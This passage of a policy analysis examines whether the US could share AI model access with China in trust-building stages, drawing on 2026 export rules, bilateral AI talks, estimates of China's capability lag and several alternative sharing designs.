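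American rules now restrict renting out chips more clearly than sharing model weights, even though weights are by far the riskier thing to hand over. A company would need a licence to rent a Chinese drug maker 800 H100s in Malaysia, but there might be no rule that plainly forbids it from sending the same drug maker the weights of a frontier model. In practice the government would probably stop such a transfer as soon as it heard of it, and no leading American developer of closed models has shown any wish to try. The weights stay in the United States mostly because developers have their own interest in keeping them secret.

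A leading state that wanted to promise model weights as the last stage of sharing would have to rebuild the licensing system for weights that the November rule removed. Without that system, the rival has no published standard to meet, and no office could certify that it had met one. The Diffusion Rule would have provided the office, but that office would almost always have refused licenses for China.

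### Talks on accidents and military use

Meanwhile, the two governments have been talking about AI safety. *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), a White House fact sheet on Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, announced on 25 September that the countries had set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which would meet next in November. They also agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' official texts, which match almost word for word, except that the American text uses "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese text uses "AI". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording.

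The near-identical texts make it harder for either government to deny later what it agreed to, but they leave most of the practical questions open. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. He suggested that a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into websites in the other country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a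 hospital.

These thresholds matter because governments will be tempted to interpret vague ones in their own favour. Suppose an American agent spent a weekend probing a Chinese ministry's website and took nothing. Washington might consider this a failed test that it didn't need to report. If Beijing found out, it would see an attack that the Americans had concealed, so a channel without agreed thresholds could lower trust.

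The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, in a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use their next meeting to share methods for testing advanced models and set up the direct channel for alerts. He also said that they would keep competing. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the AI dialogue that month.

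The two sides have described the result differently. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent, back in Washington on 20 November, said the presidents had agreed that AI should not act on its own in major military actions: "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention military decisions. It reports Xi saying that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It adds that they will draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

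The difference could be one of emphasis, since a general principle of human control would cover war too, but the general principle commits China to very little. If Beijing accepts Bessent's version, the understanding goes further than the one President Biden reached with Xi in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Even then, the promise would be hard to check, because an inspector cannot tell from the outside whether an officer approved a strike or merely watched a machine choose it. Each side could also decide for itself which operations count as "major."

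### Has a sequence of matched moves begun?

The main moves of 2026 that affected AI, in order, were these:

| Date | Move | Made by | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Eases licensing of H200 chips for China | United States | Loosens access |
| 12 June | Orders Anthropic to bar foreigners from two models | United States | Tightens access for some weeks |
| 25–26 September | Announce AI dialogue and incident channel | Both | Opens communication |
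| 19 October | Sanctions five Chinese companies over stolen AI secrets | United States | Punishes alleged theft |
| 19 November | Brings remote-access rule into force | United States | Tightens access |
| 19 November | Agree to draft an action plan; Washington reports an understanding on military AI | Both | Widens the talks |
| About 30 November | Puts export controls on advanced robots | China | Tightens trade |

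The January decision on the H200 comes closest to an opening move by Osgood's standards. The United States acted alone and gave China access to something it had lacked. But Washington did not present the decision as an effort to reduce tension or invite anything in return, and Chinese companies placed few orders, so it is unlikely to start a sequence of reciprocal concessions.

Diplomats negotiated the terms of the September and November agreements, and both sides promised the same thing at the same time. This is a good way to set up a hotline, and governments that can already agree don't need to go back to unilateral gestures. But each government learns little from such agreements about how the other would behave after receiving something of value.

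The two governments would learn more from the first use of the channel. A government that reported an accident the other side had not noticed would admit a failure and give away some information, with no guarantee that the other would do the same. If the other government later voluntarily reported an accident of its own, the two reports would be a small matched pair of moves in Osgood's sense. No alert has been publicly reported so far.

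The restrictions also conflict with Osgood's advice not to mix conciliatory steps with threats. The remote-access rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. Two days earlier, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), China's commerce ministry had said such measures "deviate from the important consensus reached by the two heads of state" and promised to retaliate if Washington persisted. Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'* reports that the ministry complained again on 1 December, listing the limits on rented chips and more than 20 measures by the American telecommunications regulator among its grievances since Trump and Xi met in Busan in 2025.

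The same list includes the October sanctions, which respond to alleged misconduct. The State Department imposed them over trade secrets that Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, took while working with companies in China, according to AP's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026). A jury had convicted him in January of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, though a judge later dismissed the espionage charges. Beijing replied that its progress in AI had nothing to do with theft. Osgood's approach allows a response to a hostile act, so the sanctions need not rule out conciliation. It would have helped if Washington had also shown how it would respond to good behaviour.

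Divisions within the American government may explain some of the mixed signals. The Bureau of Industry and Security's notice, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing it at all. Nvidia's chief executive had also just lost his job in a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy, which drew attention to chip exports. However, Bessent, who runs the Treasury, is also the official who has spoken most about the AI dialogue, and he seems to see no contradiction between the dialogue and the restrictions. In the interview in which he described the understanding on military AI, he praised the new chip restrictions and said American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against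 dangerous Chinese models.

That suggests a deliberate policy of talking about accidents while competing over capability. Staged sharing would link the two, but present evidence suggests that neither government wants this, and Trump has made clear that he does not want to share the American lead.

The year's events still allow a hopeful reading. In 1963, the hotline agreement came less than two months before the test ban treaty. China has agreed to report incidents and may be ready to exchange safety tests, two concessions that could match API access. Osgood wanted steps in several fields, so trade counts too. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes a framework for cutting tariffs on $30 billion of goods and a trade truce that runs to 10 January 2027. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official,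 told a panel that the AI talks could build confidence.

The less hopeful reading starts from McGuire's other view, that September's modest results might be close to the most the relationship could bear. Everything agreed so far requires each government to give up little, so a hostile government would have agreed to it as readily as a trustworthy one. Where cooperation would require larger concessions, the two governments have mostly added restrictions instead. The June order has lapsed, but Chinese users still have no official accounts with OpenAI or Anthropic, and large hosted sites now need a licence that they did not clearly need in October. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that the Shenzhen summit brought warm words but no major breakthrough. Within two weeks China had restricted exports of advanced robots, and hours later Washington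 warned American firms about the risks of doing business there. The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms* adds that the Trump administration had just announced plans for new 20% tariffs on Chinese goods, in line with an earlier agreement, and had threatened to double them if trade talks collapsed.

The record on staged sharing better fits the less hopeful reading. No restriction on models or chips has eased because of something China did, and China has made no public concession on AI in exchange for access. The two governments have started talking about safety, which could support such exchanges later, but they have not begun a GRIT sequence.

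Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. A small announcement there would be enough for a first move. Washington could, for example, license a site in Singapore where a few Chinese medical laboratories could use an American model, and ask for nothing specific in return. Beijing could report an accident at one of its AI companies before anyone else discovered it. Either move would do some political harm to the government making it, which is partly why the other side might take notice.

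## Does AI progress leave time for the sequence?

Suppose Washington licenses the site in Singapore, watches it for a year and then decides whether to go further. By that time American developers will have replaced the model running there, probably more than once, and a Chinese company may be giving away something just as good. The pace of progress could undermine staged sharing in several ways:

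- The rival builds a model as good as the one on offer, so the offer loses its value.
- The rival behaves well with an old model, which says little about how it would behave with a stronger one.
- The harm the rival could do keeps growing while the leader is still learning whether to trust it.

How soon an offer becomes outdated depends on the lag, and whether a good record carries over depends on how much the models change between steps. Rising stakes matter only if the possible harm grows faster than the benefits, and by more than growing trust can offset.

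### How fast the frontier moves

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on it, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Models without that ability gained only 6 points a year. Epoch fitted a straight line to the scores of the 13 reasoning models that set a record when they came out, using data collected on 1 September 2026. If the line continues, the best score in early December should be about 169, with a 90% prediction interval of 165 to 175. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing on 3 September, scored 167, close to the line.

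The speed of AI progress can change partway through a sequence. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the growth rate of its capabilities index nearly doubled in April 2024. A government that planned three year-long steps at the start of 2024 using the old rate would have expected only a little over half the progress that the new rate implies.

The research group METR uses a different measure. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds in half its attempts. That length now doubles about every four months, or grows about eightfold in a year, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, an analysis by the independent commentator scaling01 (2026). Bengio and colleagues were more cautious, writing in February that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about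 half an hour, compared with under 10 minutes a year earlier. That is at least a threefold increase, or a doubling time of at most seven and a half months.

METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks cannot reliably measure lengths above 16 hours, a level the best models had already reached, so a four-month doubling time is an extrapolation for the newest models. Neither task length nor the index measures how much harm a model could do. They also give very different impressions of the pace of progress, because task length multiplies while the index rises by roughly the same number of points each year.

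### How far China trails

The shortest estimates of the lag come from open-weight models. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, compared with three in its earlier estimate. People often apply these figures to China because Chinese companies make most of the strongest open models, but the figures include models from other countries and leave out closed Chinese ones. The average gap since January was 8 index points, which would take nearly seven months to close at 14 points a year. This doesn't match the four-month lag because the frontier advances in jumps.

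For China alone, Epoch AI found that the lag averaged seven months from 2023 to December 2025 and ranged from four to 14. Later estimates are similar. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, cites an Epoch figure of six to seven months for the Chinese model GLM 5.3 against Claude Opus 5.5.

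Estimates of how far a rival's models lag depend on the tests used. In May, CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, whereas DeepSeek's own results implied about two. On three mathematics contests, DeepSeek's model came within three percentage points of the best American model. But it scored 44% against 78% on a private programming test that CAISI had built, and 46% against 79% on a mostly private test of abstract reasoning. *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, quotes DeepSeek's technical paper as saying that the model trails by three to six months.

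In July, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 cast doubt on the longer estimates of China's lag. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American policymakers had taken comfort in a lag of six to 12 months until K3 beat the newest American models in tests of front-end coding, which builds the part of a website that users see. K3 scored 157.3 on Epoch's index. The first American model to pass that score was GPT-5.4 Pro, 133 days earlier, so K3 trailed by a little over four months. The lag would be about three months if K3's true score were at the top of its 90% interval, and about seven if it were at the bottom.

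For staged sharing, it is more useful to know how long each American model stayed ahead of every Chinese one. Epoch's data allow a rough calculation. Chinese developers have matched ten of the 13 record-setting models, and took six and a half months on average. These are some of the cases:

| American model | Release | First Chinese model to match its score | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Qwen3-235B Thinking, July 2025 | 4 months |
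| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 9 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 8 months |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 7 months |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 5 months |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | None in the data | More than 5 months |

These times are counted from the day of release, so a leader that offers a three-month-old model has already used up three months of its lead.

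Some Chinese reports make the gap sound much smaller. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3% in October, the lowest on record. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports a similar figure, 2.7%, from a Stanford index that used people's ratings of two models' answers, compared side by side. The best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one 1,464. If those points work like chess ratings, people would prefer the American model in about 56% of comparisons. Two models can be that close on everyday questions and still be months apart on hard ones.

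The gap also varies by field. The British and American testing bodies jointly tested how well Kimi K3 could attack computers (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They gave it 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. K3 did not manage to run code of its choosing on the target with any of them, while the most capable American models did so with 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. The testers didn't convert these results into months, but a leader worried mainly about cyberattacks may have a longer lead in that field than the general index suggests.

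### Steps of a week, two months or a year

The table assumes that the three steps are equally long and that the leader offers one model at the start and never replaces it. It also assumes that the index rises by 14 points a year and that task length doubles every four months. The last three columns show when the rival would match the model if the lag were short, typical or the longest Epoch has recorded.

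| Length of each step | Index gain over three steps | Growth in task length over three steps | Four-month lag | Seven-month lag | 14-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.8 points | 1.1 times | After the sequence | After the sequence | After the sequence |
| Two months | 7 points | 2.8 times | As the third step begins | A month after the sequence | After the sequence |
| Twelve months | 42 points | 512 times | Four months into the first step | Seven months into the first step | Two months into the second step |

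With year-long steps and a four-month lag, the antibiotic laboratory could get an equally good Chinese model four months after opening its account. The leader would hand over the weights two years in, at the start of the third step. By then, the rival would have had its own equivalent for 20 months. The lead would have to exceed two years for the weights to be worth having. The 42 points in the last row are about the difference between GPT-4, which scored 126 in March 2023, and GPT-6 Astra. A government would probably not care in September 2026 whether it received the weights of GPT-4.

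This result depends much more on the leader keeping the same model than on the length of the lag. With year-long steps, it holds for any lag under two years, and the longest lag Epoch has recorded is 14 months. Companies normally add new models to an API as they release them, so the rival's API access need not become outdated while the leader stays ahead. If the leader also promised the weights of its best model at the time of the transfer, they would remain a valuable reward. But the rival would receive a model it had used only briefly, having earned most of its good record with weaker ones.

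A model can also stay useful to some people in the rival state after one of that state's companies matches it. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) analyses whether to release a model that could be used for harm. Withholding it delays only people who can't get something comparable elsewhere. A government can steal, distil or build a substitute, while a hospital or a small laboratory may have to wait much longer. The antibiotic laboratory might therefore value an American account well after Beijing had stopped caring about it, especially since the account comes with computing power.

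The leader also has less to lose from handing over an older model. If the rival is seven months behind and the leader transfers the weights five months after release, the rival gains two months. A transfer after seven months gives away almost nothing of military value, but the leader can't expect much in return. A cautious leader would be tempted to wait that long and still call the transfer the final step.

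### What a longer step teaches

A leader might conclude that the steps should be as short as possible, but short steps provide less evidence. Commey's model offers a way to compare the two effects. It treats the time until a rival finds a substitute as random, with the same chance in every month. If the average is *m* months, the chance that the rival still has no substitute after *t* months is:

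*e*<sup>−*t*/*m*</sup>

The same formula can describe how long a hostile rival goes without an abuse that the leader notices. Suppose that takes four months on average, and matching the model takes seven. Starting from trust of 0.5, a single clean step would then have these effects:

| Length of the step | Chance that the rival has not matched the model | Leader's trust after a clean step |
|---|---|---|
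| One week | 97% | 0.51 |
| Two months | 75% | 0.62 |
| Twelve months | 18% | 0.95 |

After a week, the leader still has something valuable to offer but has learned almost nothing about the rival. It would learn a great deal in a year, but by then it would probably have nothing left to offer. Three two-month steps with no detected abuse would raise trust to 0.82, with a 42% chance that the model was still ahead. The figures for matching probably overstate the chance that the rival catches up during a short step, because in Epoch's data no Chinese developer matched a record-setting model within three months. The four-month figure for abuse is invented. If a hostile rival is patient enough to wait for the weights, as in the earlier worked example, the leader learns nothing from a longer step either.

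Governments can act faster than once a year. Khrushchev answered Kennedy's speech in five days, and Gorbachev answered Bush in eight. A reply that fast shows that the other government is paying attention and can get its agencies to agree on something. That is enough for some purposes. For example, the leader could open a few accounts on Monday, and the rival could report an AI accident by Friday. But neither government could learn in a week whether the other was misusing what it had received, because misuse takes time to commit and longer to discover.

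Two-month steps seem possible for API access but very optimistic for hosted deployment or the transfer of weights. The American rule on remote access gave existing data centres 90 days just to obtain a licence, and a site where foreign inspectors had to approve the machines and software would presumably take longer.

### Does a good record carry over to a stronger model?

A rival that behaved well with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the summer of 2024 would have passed up few opportunities to misuse it. The model could summarise papers and write short programs. By March 2026 the best American model scored 28 points higher on the index, and the frontier would move just as far in the two years before a weight transfer. A general with no interest in the older model might want the newer one very much, and the leader could learn nothing about him from the rival's clean record.

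Short steps reduce this problem. In two months the frontier gains about 2.3 points, less than half the width of the 90% interval around Kimi K3's score. A government that wasn't tempted by the previous model is unlikely to be tempted by one so close to it.

A small rise in general ability can come with a large change in one dangerous skill. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) notes that a model's performance improves smoothly in training, while particular abilities may appear abruptly. When K3 came out, it was 5 points behind the best model in Epoch's data, or about four months of progress. Yet in the browser test, the top American models took control about half the time and K3 never did. The comparison is loose, because the testers may not have used the American model that led Epoch's list. But it suggests that the leading state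 should test each new model for dangerous skills before assuming that the old record applies.

A defender of staged sharing can reply that most of what the leader learns while the rival uses one model would still be true after a better one is installed. The leader wants to know whether Beijing lets inspectors in at short notice, answers questions honestly and punishes a laboratory that breaks the rules, and whether the methods of checking work. A year of running a hosted site would reveal a good deal about this.

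The reply is strongest for practical matters. If the two sides have agreed on how to approve software updates and replace broken machines, they can use the same procedure for the next model. It is weaker for intentions, because a government that allows inspections of a medical site may refuse them once the site has military value. The methods also become less reliable over time. Models like Claude Mythos Preview will presumably help people look for flaws in the enclaves that protect the weights, so an enclave that kept out the rival's engineers in 2027 might fail once they have a 2029 model.

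A slow sequence could also outlast the government that began it. If the first of three year-long steps began in January 2027, the weights would be due in January 2029, the month the next American president takes office. Beijing's trust in the United States would then depend on someone who had promised it nothing. With two-month steps, the sequence would end by July 2027, under the president who began it.

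This argument depends on whether the rival's conduct is shaped mainly by its general attitude to agreements or by what each model would let it do. If attitude matters more, a record with an old model remains useful for years. Otherwise, the leader has to start again whenever a model gains a dangerous new skill. The experiments and cases described earlier at least partly support the second view, since players who cooperated at low stakes often stopped when the stakes rose.

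### When the stakes grow faster than trust

Even a record that carries over perfectly might not be enough, because a more capable model requires more trust. Trust can be expressed as odds, the chance that the rival is trustworthy divided by the chance that it is hostile. Trust of 0.5 is odds of 1, and trust of 0.9 is odds of 9. The leader gains on average from handing over the weights only if the odds exceed the harm from abuse divided by the benefit from good use. If *b* is again the chance that a hostile rival behaves well during a step, a clean step multiplies the odds by 1/*b*.

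Suppose that ratio is 9, the odds start at 1, and each clean year multiplies them by four, so *b* is 0.25. After two years the odds are 16, and the leader can go ahead. Now suppose that better models double the ratio every year. The required odds rise to 18 after one year, 36 after two, 72 after three and 144 after four, while the actual odds are 4, 16, 64 and 256. The actual odds don't exceed the required odds until the fourth year. If each clean year only doubled the odds, they would stay at one-ninth of the required level, and the transfer would never become sensible.

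So the sequence can work only if each clean step raises the odds that the rival can be trusted by more than progress raises the ratio of harm to benefit. Models can become more dangerous without raising that ratio, because the same progress that makes a model better at designing weapons also makes it better at finding antibiotics. If harm and benefit both doubled each year, the required trust would not change. The objection holds only if harm grows faster than benefit, which is plausible for a model that can break into power grids and much less so for one that only reads medical papers.

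Nobody has measured how fast the ratio of harm to benefit grows, and the two measures of progress imply very different rates. If the ratio rose in line with task length, it would grow eightfold in a year. The leader would then need a year-long test in which a hostile rival had less than a one-in-eight chance of behaving well throughout. If the ratio rose in line with the index, by a few percent a year, almost any real evidence about the rival would be enough. The actual rate may well fall outside the range of these two estimates, since a single new skill can matter more than a general improvement.

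Shorter steps help here only if taking more of them gives the leader more evidence. The leader may learn something each time the rival answers a new request, and would then learn more from six requests a year than from one. But if it learns mainly by waiting for misuse to come to light, splitting the year into six steps doesn't help.

### If the lag changes

Several developments could lengthen the lag, but not all of them would help the sequence. Suppose the leader's new model is 7 points ahead of the rival's best and both sides gain 14 points a year, so the rival needs six months to match it. AI that does AI research might double the leader's speed to 28 points a year. If the rival's speed stayed the same, it would still match the original model in six months. But after a year, the leader's newest model would be 21 points ahead, and the rival would need 18 months to match it. The leader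 would have more time before the rival matched each new model, but its models would also change twice as much during each step, which would make a good record harder to carry over from one step to the next.

A shortage of chips in the rival state, by contrast, would lengthen its lag. If the shortage halved the rival's speed to 7 points a year, the rival would need 12 months instead of six to match the original model. Ahmed reports that the lag may widen to nine months as the United States tightens chip controls and acts against distillation. Nine months would still be too short for one year-long step.

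Ending distillation might have a larger effect. Heffernan reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that America's roughly sixteenfold advantage in computing for training would give it a lead of about 13 months if Chinese developers could not distil American models, and that distillation cuts that lead by about half. The estimate is reported secondhand and depends on how computing translates into ability, so it may be well off. If it is roughly right, expanding API access as the first stage of sharing could use up some of the time needed for the later stages, because the rival would get more answers to train on than it already gets through covert accounts.

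Pilz and colleagues explain why a lead can persist while the technology spreads. As training becomes cheaper, more groups can build a model of a given ability. Training an image classifier to a certain accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But the same savings let the largest spenders build something better, so they tend to reach each new ability first. The exception is a task where performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits almost perfectly for two decades, and users would hardly notice a better one. If the antibiotic laboratory's work had such a ceiling, a good enough model would serve it for years, however fast the frontier moved.

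Nobody knows which pace to plan for. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that between now and 2030 progress will slow because of data or energy shortages, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically because AI speeds up AI research. If both countries fell back to 6 points a year, three one-year steps would span 18 points instead of 42, and a rival 5 points behind would need ten months to catch up. A one-year step would still be slightly too long, but six-month steps would become realistic for a single model. At 28 points a year, three one-year steps would span 84 points, twice the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, so any plan based on today's models would be guesswork.

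If the leader slowed down alone, the rival would overtake it. This is why Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that democracies can slow their development only by as much as their companies lead China's. Qian quotes that passage in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* and describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. None had a clear answer. Qian argues that the worry is partly psychological, because officials still fear that China is about to catch up even when tests repeatedly show that it is behind. A government with that fear could have an 18-month lead and still think it too small to share anything.

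## Can the sequence be redesigned to keep pace?

Suppose the leader releases a new model on 1 January and opens API access the same day. If each stage lasts two months, hosted deployment begins on 1 March and the rival receives the weights on 1 May. If the rival trails by four months, its own developers will have matched the model by then, so the weights will be worth almost nothing to it.

The leader would also be handing over the weights before it trusted the rival enough. Say its trust starts at 0.5 and it wants 0.9 before it transfers weights. If a hostile rival would commit an abuse that the leader notices once every four months on average, four clean months raise trust to 0.73, and reaching 0.9 takes almost nine. If a hostile rival would behave well until it had the weights, trust stays at 0.5. Researchers have published some possible remedies, mostly for other purposes. Others are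 inferences from the problem itself.

### A right to recent models

The leader could promise to share weights after a fixed delay instead of promising a named model. From the third step on, the rival would receive the weights of whatever had been the best American model two months earlier. On 1 May that would be the best model of 1 March, which the rival's developers would need another two months to match on their own. The promise would still be worth about as much a year later, provided the leader stayed four months ahead.

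This design is an inference, since no published plan seems to offer a rival state such a right. The most similar proposal is one of the four release policies that Commey compares, in which selected defenders get a model first and the public gets it after a fixed window. The leader's banks and power companies could likewise use the delay to fix weaknesses. Suppose they need two months on average, the rival needs an average of four to find a substitute, and each side's chance of finishing stays constant from month to month. With a two-month window, there would be only about a 52% chance that the defenders are ready before the rival has either the model or a substitute.

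A rolling right means there is always another model to withhold, so the weight transfer is no longer the last step. But withholding is a modest punishment, because a rival that lost the right would keep the weights it already had and slip from two months behind to four. A hostile government might accept that delay in order to commit one serious abuse.

The leader would give up half its lead, or more if it underestimated the lag. If the rival actually trailed by seven months, a two-month delay would give away five months of that lead. The rival's engineers could also build on each model they received, which would shrink their own lag. The leader would then have to shorten the delay again to keep the right worth having.

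Automatic delivery is dangerous too. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, so a right to delivery after two months would have obliged Washington to hand over the model's weights in June, the same month it barred foreigners from two newer Anthropic models. Any leader would insist on an exception for dangerous models. Those are often the models a rival most wants, so the right might cover little of what the rival wants. Automatic delivery works better for API access or a hosted site, where the leader can still withdraw a model after delivering it.

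### Conditions written in advance

Talks could take longer than the steps. If the two governments negotiated for two months before each step, the leader would hand over the weights on 1 September, four months after the rival had matched the model. The governments could avoid this delay by agreeing at the outset which verified act triggers each step. For example, a hosted site might open two weeks after inspectors confirmed the rival's list of large data centres. They could also agree the penalties in advance, so that one laboratory's breach closed one account and only a breach by the government ended the programme. The rival would benefit because the leader could not invent new reasons for a cut-off.

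Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines conditions of this kind for a different purpose, deciding when countries that have capped AI training may raise the cap. He surveyed arms control and environmental treaties and found none that named the specific conditions under which it would end. They mostly cover what happens when a state wants to leave. Finke also finds that accurate conditions tend to be hard to verify. A date is easy to check but doesn't measure safety, while "AI is now safe enough" describes what the parties want but leaves them much room to disagree about whether it has been met.

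His recommendation is therefore cautious. Governments would fix a period and set up an organisation at the start to write the conditions for what follows. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice, which is about the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre. In staged sharing, the rival is only four months behind, so a notice period that is short for a treaty would last longer than the model stays valuable. The conditions should be easier to write, though, because inspectors can count chips more easily than experts can agree that AI is safe.

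Belfield's published proposal for a Secure Chips Agreement is a closer match, though it concerns chips rather than AI models. Under the agreement, only countries whose AI regulation met international safeguards could import the most advanced chips. He expects the institutions to take years or decades to build, and he puts agreements with adversaries in the last phase of his plan for an allied AI project.

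Nobody seems to have written such conditions for a rival's access to models. The difficulty is that a patient, hostile rival could learn from a published condition exactly how to earn the weights. Finke expects companies with money at stake to work on meeting a condition whatever its purpose, and governments would presumably do the same. So the condition has to be something a hostile government would dislike doing. If only one hostile government in nine would admit inspectors to its main training sites, admitting them would immediately raise the leader's trust from 0.5 to 0.9.

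Written conditions do nothing about the model's age. In the common case they only bring the transfer back to 1 May.

### Several fields at once

Osgood advised governments to vary the field of their initiatives. Taking small steps in several fields at once could also save time, because the leader would collect several pieces of evidence in the same two months.

Taking steps in several fields at once helps the leader recognise a disorganised hostile rival quickly, but not a patient one. If a hostile rival were equally and independently likely in each of five fields to commit an abuse that the leader would notice, two clean months would raise trust from 0.5 to 0.92, compared with 0.62 for one field. But the fields are not independent, because one government directs the rival's conduct in all five. If half of hostile governments are disciplined enough to behave well everywhere until they have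 the weights, two clean months in five fields raise trust only to 0.65, and adding more fields cannot raise it above 0.67.

Suitable steps are easy to find. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) suggest that Washington pay for security work that benefits everyone, such as fixing flaws in open-source code on a large scale, and reassure Beijing that it does not mean to destabilise the Communist Party's rule. MacCarthy proposes that a neutral standards body set tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and that authorised auditors certify models from both countries. Washington could require American platforms such as Hugging Face to host foreign open models only if they had passed, and China might adopt a similar system. Certified Chinese models would then keep their American customers, a reward that does not require the leader to share weights.

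These steps come from published proposals, but the idea of running them alongside staged sharing is an inference. Adding fields also adds agencies that can damage goodwill between the two states. In November 2026, the American government could not keep its messages on chips and accidents separate, and it would now have to coordinate five messages instead of two.

### Stopping at the hosted site

The leader could decide never to transfer weights. In the earlier illustrative calculation, this cuts its expected loss from *L* to 0.28*L*. The provider could also keep the hosted model up to date by installing each new model at the site. From 1 March the hosted model would be four months ahead of the rival's own, and it would still be four months ahead a year later.

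A hostile rival with no prospect of getting the weights has less reason to wait, so it might attack the site as soon as the site opens. To prevent this, the sharing state can make continued cooperation worthwhile by supplying new models. With the earlier example's figures, new models worth 2 a year to a hostile rival would be enough, compared with 20 a year if it held the weights.

The leader still has to decide whether to open the site at all, with trust at 0.62 or less on 1 March. Opening it is sensible if the harm from abuse would be at most about 1.6 times the benefit from good use. That might be true of a site that the provider runs in a third country, but it is unlikely to be true of one that the rival runs.

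*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) comes close to this design. It suggests that an international body could acquire or develop AI and reward members with its safe technology for, say, restricting military AI. Extending such ideas to a permanent hosted site for a rival state is an inference.

The rival would mainly object that it could never use the model without the leader's consent. One remedy would be to give the leader, the rival and the host country each a key to the site, with any two able to keep the model running. The leader could then not shut the site down on its own in a quarrel over tariffs, but it would also need the host country's help to stop a real abuse. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* lists control by several parties as a way to prevent risky training runs. Applying it to a hosted site would need new engineering and a host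 that both governments trusted.

### Money, products or a say

A rival could get some of what it wants from AI without access to a model. An American developer could search for antibiotics on the laboratory's behalf and share the patents. The leader's companies could pay part of their revenue into a joint fund, or the rival could get a vote on which risky models anyone may train.

None of these goes out of date in four months, and a share of revenue may grow as the models improve. Payments can be as small and frequent as the five-yen transactions in the experiments by Yamagishi and colleagues, so the leader never has much at risk.

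Several published proposals use rewards of this sort. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) describes a treaty project that would give some influence over AI and a share of its benefits to states that would otherwise be left behind in a race, without necessarily showing them the project's research. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests that distributing AI resources could persuade non-frontier states to join a treaty. China is close to the frontier, so it has less to gain from such rewards and more to lose by giving up its own models.

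A rival that receives money can spend it on chips. It also has little reason to believe that the payments will last because, as Stafford and Trager argued, the leader no longer needs to pay once it is far enough ahead. An American president would also have to explain to Congress why US companies were paying China. A vote is harder to cancel quietly, but a hostile rival could use it to hold back the leader while continuing its own work in secret.

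### Verification before any offer

Many of these designs fail if the leader cannot detect abuse, which is a reason to build the means of verification first. Brundage and Werner expect the two governments to verify their commitments by tracking the use of computing power. They suggest as a model the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear tests. A similar trial for AI could start with one data centre in each country and no promise to share models.

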